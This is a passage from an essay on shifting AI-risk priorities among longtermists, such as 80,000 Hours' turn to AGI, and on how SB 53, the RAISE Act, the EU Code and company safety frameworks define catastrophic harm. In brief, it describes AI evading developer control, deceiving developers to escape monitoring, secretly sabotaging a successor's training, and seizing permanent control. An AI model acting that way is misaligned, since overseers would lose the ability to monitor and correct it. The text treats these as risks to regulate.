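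Coefficient Giving says the work has become more tractable. Researchers can now test safety methods on capable AI systems instead of mostly theorising about them, and its technical safety team found enough good projects to raise its spending from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. This is a plausible defence. The early grants may also have been so much better than other uses of the money that an extra dollar could do much less good than before and still be well spent. But the number of fundable projects doesn't show how much each one reduces the risk, which nobody can measure directly.

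### The 80,000 Hours decision

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. Its main reason, according to *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), was that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. It also thought that governments had not yet settled laws and norms for AI, so there was still time to influence them.

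80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. It would keep its old articles online but might promote them less. Its job board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, but only those that met a higher standard.

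The decision affected other existential threats as well as poverty. 80,000 Hours still planned to cover pandemics where AI makes them more likely, but it suggested that somebody else might start a careers service for nuclear security and the rest of biosecurity. People who want to prevent nuclear war can therefore object to the change just as reasonably as those focused on malaria.

80,000 Hours says that its values have not changed at all and that it is still trying to do the most good for others over the long term. It says the world has changed instead. Its direction was no surprise, since it had ranked AI first for nine years and many of its staff already thought AI risk mattered most.

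A critic on the EA Forum argued that 80,000 Hours had always existed to help people compare problems, and was now telling them that "the analysis is done". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always needed to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, and a charity that distributes bednets doesn't have to reconsider every other cause each year. But someone who thinks AGI is decades away, or who cares most about people alive today, gets less help from 80,000 Hours than before, even if its purpose hasn't changed.

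The organisation could have done more to hand on its old work. It directed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good for other careers advice, and to the Centre for Effective Altruism for building the movement. For nuclear security, it could only hope that somebody would step in. It admitted that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected, which by its own formula makes an extra hour of work there more valuable. The announcement doesn't mention consulting donors or readers beforehand.

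It is also unclear what would make 80,000 Hours change back. It said it would look for signs that the plan was failing, but would need fairly strong reasons to abandon it. A commenter, untanglerfish, asked for a firmer commitment, such as a public promise to return to a broader range of causes if AI systems failed to reach a named benchmark by 2030. This would have been a good idea, because an organisation that has hired staff, built contacts and attracted readers for one cause will find it hard to admit that the reason for choosing it no longer holds.

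In January 2026, 80,000 Hours revised its AGI timeline from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept its strategy. A few years' delay is probably too little to reverse that decision, but without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell how much delay would be enough.

### From extinction to concentrated power

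In a May 2026 post, Hutchinson describes a change like the one Ord fears, from neglected dangers to popular causes. A decade ago, she writes, people who cared about the very distant future mostly wanted to prevent human extinction. She thinks they now worry much more about a small group using AI to take extreme power, even when they don't expect this to kill everyone.

Besides the way AI itself has developed, one possible justification is that more people now work on giving it the right goals, so one more researcher may add less. Another reason is that the US federal government, in her view, is unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers, which could make it easier for politicians or company executives to take control.

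But Hutchinson also lists influences that could have changed people's minds without giving them a good reason to. The upheaval on OpenAI's board in 2023 made the ambitions of people in AI companies vivid, even to those who should already have expected them. The United States has become more divided, so protecting its democracy feels more urgent. Many newcomers to AI safety don't care about the distant future and find dictatorship more plausible than extinction, so longtermists have an incentive, perhaps unconscious, to talk about what unites the coalition. She suspects that she is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

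Tobias Häberli, who works at an organisation that had just launched a biodefence fellowship, questioned part of her description of the trend. He agreed that priorities had changed over the previous two years, but he remembered more discussion of hopeful long-term futures a decade ago and thought the focus on extinction had been unusually strong just before the change. On his account, longtermists may be partly returning to older interests.

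MacAskill offered some evidence that Hutchinson was right. He had surveyed people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, asking them to rank causes for a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. The combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decisions, tied with governance after AGI
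5. Biological risk
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who can't communicate
9. The governance of space

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably self-selected. People who wanted to draw attention to concentrated power may have been more likely to respond. The survey also happened only once, so it can't show how opinions have changed.

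The ranking also does not mean that the respondents considered concentrated power the greater danger. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing concentrated power, after adjusting for quality. If the value of an extra hour of work falls in proportion to the work already being done, and AI safety gets ten times as much work, a respondent could consider misaligned AI nine times as large a problem and still send the next person to work on concentrated power. MacAskill thinks the new interest in concentrated power is partly a correction of this imbalance.

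His estimate is a personal judgement, but it suggests that little of the old work has stopped. Coefficient Giving's grants also suggest this. Its AI safety budget is growing quickly, and its spending on biosecurity, which ranked only fifth in the survey, rose at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026. So far, the change seems to have affected what longtermists discuss more than what they fund.

Some of the reasons for the change had also been discussed before it happened. One commenter listed many earlier posts on whether longtermists should look beyond extinction. But no organisation seems to have said in advance what would lead it to give concentrated power more weight. It is also harder to tell whether people consented to the change here than at a funder, because a loose community has no board or donors who could approve it.

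People outside the movement are worried too. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts expected power centralisation to be among the five AI risks that do the most severe harm over the next five years, along with dangerous capabilities and weapons. Their forecast supports the view that the danger is real, but it doesn't show that anyone could hold such power forever, which a longtermist would need to believe before ranking the danger with extinction. It also doesn't resolve Hutchinson's worry that longtermists are adopting a concern because so many other people share it.

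Whether the charge of drift is fair depends most on what people do about concentrated power. Few people work on the narrow problem of stopping a company's executives from secretly using AI to seize control of a government, while many experienced campaigners and wealthy donors are already involved in the much broader problem of defending American democracy. A longtermist who moved from biosecurity to ordinary election campaigning would be doing what Ord feared, unless they could explain how one more campaigner would affect the distant future.

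Some work helps against both extinction and tyranny, so people don't always have to choose between them. Hutchinson gives the example of protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, who could reveal either a dangerous system or an executive's plan to misuse one. Slowing AI development would also give governments more time to prepare for both. A commenter added that a dictator might hand more control to AI systems to stay in power, which would make it easier for those systems to take over.

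## Which harms AI laws and company safety rules put first

Since January 2026, Californian law has protected employees who report dangers at companies building the most powerful AI models, but mainly when the danger meets the state's definition of "catastrophic risk". It protects an engineer who warns that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, but one who thinks the same model is unfair to older job applicants has to rely on other laws. AI companies draw a similar line when they decide which dangers can delay a new model. By defining dangers this way, legislators and companies rank harms as firmly as funders do when they set budgets.

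### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, gives the definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

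- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, began with a different definition. The original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to result from weapons or from conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. It didn't have to come from a single incident, so a system that stole a total of $1 billion from thousands of people might have qualified.

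Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The new text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's definition almost word for word, so it covers smaller disasters than the original and adds loss of control. Developers must still publish safety plans and report incidents, but the amendment removed the original's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

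A "catastrophic risk" under these laws can involve as few as 51 deaths, whereas a global catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill 800 million people. The laws cover an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone, but they give it no more weight than a chemical attack that could kill 51 people. They prioritize certain kinds of sudden disaster, whether or not humanity could recover.

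Many serious harms fall outside the definition:

- A hiring program that unfairly rejects a million people neither kills anyone nor destroys property.
- A chatbot that encourages people to kill themselves harms them one at a time, and none of the three named causes clearly applies.
- A company that replaces 10,000 workers with AI has done nothing the definition covers.
- A gang that uses AI to attack hospitals, and closely directs the attack itself, also seems to fall outside it, even if 60 patients die, because the attack had human oversight.
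- Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, however many people it kills.

The last two examples show that a harm doesn't count just because it is severe. The laws concentrate on what AI might do by itself and on weapons that few people could make without it.

They also set stricter reporting rules for loss of control than for other dangers. A developer in California must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a frontier model and this injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

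### What AI companies test for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so much that people lose control. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

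OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to having the ability.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold.
- Net new: people couldn't have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

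If 5 million people earning $60,000 a year lost their jobs to AI, they would lose $300 billion a year in wages. That would meet the severity threshold if lost wages count as economic damage. But the losses would probably build up over years, and governments could respond with benefits and retraining, so the last criterion would exclude unemployment however large it became. Discrimination might not count as "net new", since employers discriminated long before AI.

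The April 2025 version of the framework also dropped persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, as a tracked category. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts criticised the removal of persuasion, while others praised the clearer categories.

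OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. It gave practical reasons, including that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. So a danger that could kill millions can leave the main list because it is hard to test for.

California's law and the European Union's rules later led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, in another document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with them, includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels of danger for it, as it does for the other three.

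Google and OpenAI work with much the same technology but reached opposite conclusions about whether to include manipulation in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in September, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the category and also introduces lower thresholds for some risks that are significant but not severe.

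Anthropic comes closest to the ranking that longtermists defend. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means the most severe potential harms from AI, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy gives no number of deaths and expressly declines to adopt SB 53's definition. It sets thresholds for four abilities or uses:

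- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping well-funded teams to develop new ones, which could do as much damage as Covid-19 or more
- having enough independence and access to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating research, above all on AI itself, fast enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power

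The sabotage threshold resembles an existential risk factor, since the sabotage itself might not hurt anyone. For example, an AI system could secretly change how its successor is trained.

Anthropic has changed these categories several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy has a single threshold for automated research, and its weapons thresholds mention chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic includes all four kinds, as well as cyberattacks, in the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

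A company's list of dangers shows what it watches for, but not how much it would give up to prevent them. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its most demanding recommendations unless other developers do the same. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies fear that stopping alone would put less careful rivals in the lead, so they weigh preventing even the dangers at the top of their lists against keeping up with competitors.

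### How Europe's list became shorter

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. In the Act, the term doesn't mean a risk of systemic problems such as inequality, or of one failure setting off others.

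Discrimination could meet this definition, since it violates a fundamental right and a popular model could spread it to millions of decisions. But the Act doesn't list the risks that companies must assess. Independent experts worked out the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks that companies could consider.

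Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act told the European Commission in a letter that it was dangerous and undemocratic to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the Code did too little to protect access to reliable information. Some companies wanted the Code to demand less, and Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it went far beyond the Act.

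The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the four risks that every company that signs must treat as systemic, but it partly addressed the critics' concerns. Companies must also look for other systemic risks that their models could create, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code lists many possible examples, among them discrimination, harm to privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power, but each company judges whether any of these is a systemic risk in its own case.

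This difference affects what companies write. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of versions of one developer's safety framework. The framework defines systemic risk broadly enough to include discrimination and other harm to fundamental rights, as well as harm to society at large. However, its four primary categories are the four that the Code makes mandatory, and none is specifically for discrimination.

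### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025, the British government announced a narrower focus for its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

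The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work wouldn't change. If he was right, the announcement mostly made an existing priority official. But researchers who study biased AI learned from it to expect little help from the institute.

The new list also includes terrible crimes that aren't steps towards extinction. The government created a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. The word "security" favours harms that criminals or enemies cause on purpose over harms that are usually unintended, such as those caused by an employer's biased software.

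### Where the thresholds come from

A careful ranking would compare the harms on the list with those left off it, but the thresholds show little sign of this. The table divides each money threshold by the matching number of casualties to show how much damage counts as much as one casualty.

| Document | Casualties | Damage | Damage per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
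| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

The last column varies tenfold, but it should be roughly constant if the thresholds came from weighing lives against money. Only the lowest figure is close to the $11.8 million that US transport officials use as the value of a life, and these texts count serious injuries as well as deaths. The thresholds look like round numbers chosen for convenience.

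Documents from the California State Assembly show that an earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. The final version halved this but kept the $1 billion threshold. New York then adopted California's figure to make the two laws consistent. This makes compliance easier for companies, which can follow one definition in both states, but it isn't evidence that 50 was the right number.

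The law's reasons for choosing these harms are also brief. SB 53 cites an expert report and testimony at legislative hearings, and names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, but doesn't compare them with discrimination or unemployment. OpenAI chooses its categories through what it calls a holistic assessment, using its own research and outside advice. That assessment isn't a published comparison that others can check, though it may well be careful.

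The *Lancet* Commission's scores couldn't have guided any of these documents, which were all published earlier. The scores also don't compare AI-driven unemployment or discrimination with an AI disaster. MIT's survey of experts is more relevant because it compares AI risks with one another, and it put power centralisation among the most severe. Neither state's law mentions that danger, and the EU Code only suggests it. Of the two companies' policies, only Anthropic's comes close, by referring to the balance of power.

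So the lists are based mostly on judgements about which disasters could be worst and which abilities companies can test for. These judgements may be right. A new disease could clearly kill far more people than any hiring program. The lack of a comparison matters more for large, slow harms such as unemployment, where the right ranking isn't obvious.

SB 53's regular updates may not correct the problem. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The law doesn't require the same review of "catastrophic risk", so officials will regularly reconsider which companies the law covers but not which harms. New York's version is better on this point because the office that enforces it can recommend any change to the law in its annual reports from 2028.

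### Reasons to keep the list short

OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A company that tested for 40 harms before every release might do all the tests badly. Another good reason to put the most severe risks first is that some can't be undone, such as a virus that has spread around the world, whereas an employer can compensate people whom a biased program rejected.

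Short lists are also easier to enforce. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court can apply that rule because it can count casualties and examine what the model did. If the definition of catastrophic risk included "harm to social equality", companies wouldn't know what they had to disclose, and a court would struggle to decide whether they had lied.

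Other laws already cover some of the harms left out. American civil rights law bans discrimination in hiring whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and the EU AI Act has separate rules for AI used in employment. Few existing laws cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control, so a new law adds more there, which is the neglectedness argument applied to legislation.

The argument depends on the other laws working, though. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including employment. A rejected applicant may also never learn that a program made the decision. Labour law gives most workers little protection if an employer replaces them because AI is cheaper. The argument is therefore convincing about discrimination where courts enforce the law, but much less convincing about unemployment.

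### Reasons to widen it

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that technical experts shouldn't decide alone which harms count. They think safety depends on both an AI system and the people and institutions around it. This criticism applies more to companies than to legislatures. California's definition went through public hearings and votes. OpenAI consults outsiders, but an internal group approves the accounts of how each danger could arise, and executives can overrule the group's recommendations.

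Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much of it addresses practical faults in existing systems, for instance by making models harder to trick or easier to understand. They worry that equating safety with existential risk could drive away researchers who don't share that concern and give the public a false picture of the field.

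The review shows that safety research is broader than the company lists suggest. Laws don't necessarily need to be as broad, because regulators have to decide which failures to punish, while a research field has room for thousands of projects. Work on the harms that companies list can also reduce harms they leave out. For example, a method that stops people from tricking a model into describing a nerve agent may also stop them from tricking it into revealing someone's medical records.

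Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty make the most specific demand for a longer list of harms in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, also from 2025. They argue that AI safety neglects automation's effects on jobs and income inequality. They recommend more support for workers who have to change jobs, and licensing schemes that would pay people whose work companies use to train AI.

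Adding unemployment to SB 53 would be a poor way to deal with it, though it may well deserve as much political attention as some of the harms on the short lists. Testers can check before release whether a model helps people make weapons, but how many jobs it destroys depends on what thousands of employers do afterwards. Taxes, benefits and training suit the problem better. It would be a mistake to assume the short list covers everything that matters about AI and never pass laws to deal with the rest.

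The risk of extinction is another reason to look beyond sudden disasters. A law that counts only harm from a single incident will miss accumulative risk, in which no one event looks catastrophic. People who fear gradual disempowerment should therefore find these definitions too narrow, even if they care only about existential risk.

### Building resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan suggest a way around part of this dispute in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society at a pace set largely by how fast people and organisations change. They argue for reforming institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

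Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer from an AI system acting alone, a human gang using AI, and an ordinary software fault. SB 53's definition covers only the AI system acting alone. Better monitoring for new diseases would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, and good unemployment insurance would help people who lose their jobs for any reason.

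OpenAI's framework supports the case for this work. OpenAI dropped persuasion from it partly because the problem needs solutions across society, and warns in it that there are few societal safeguards against a new biological weapon that could kill millions. In both cases, a company can reduce the danger from its own models but can't protect people from models built by others.

Governments that invested in resilience would still have to decide which harms come first, for example when choosing between backup systems for hospitals and support for unemployed workers. The fact that resilience is neglected also doesn't show how much harm an extra dollar would prevent. Resilience would help least in the worst cases. A society can recover from a cyberattack or a recession, but there might be no institutions left to respond if AI systems had taken control permanently.
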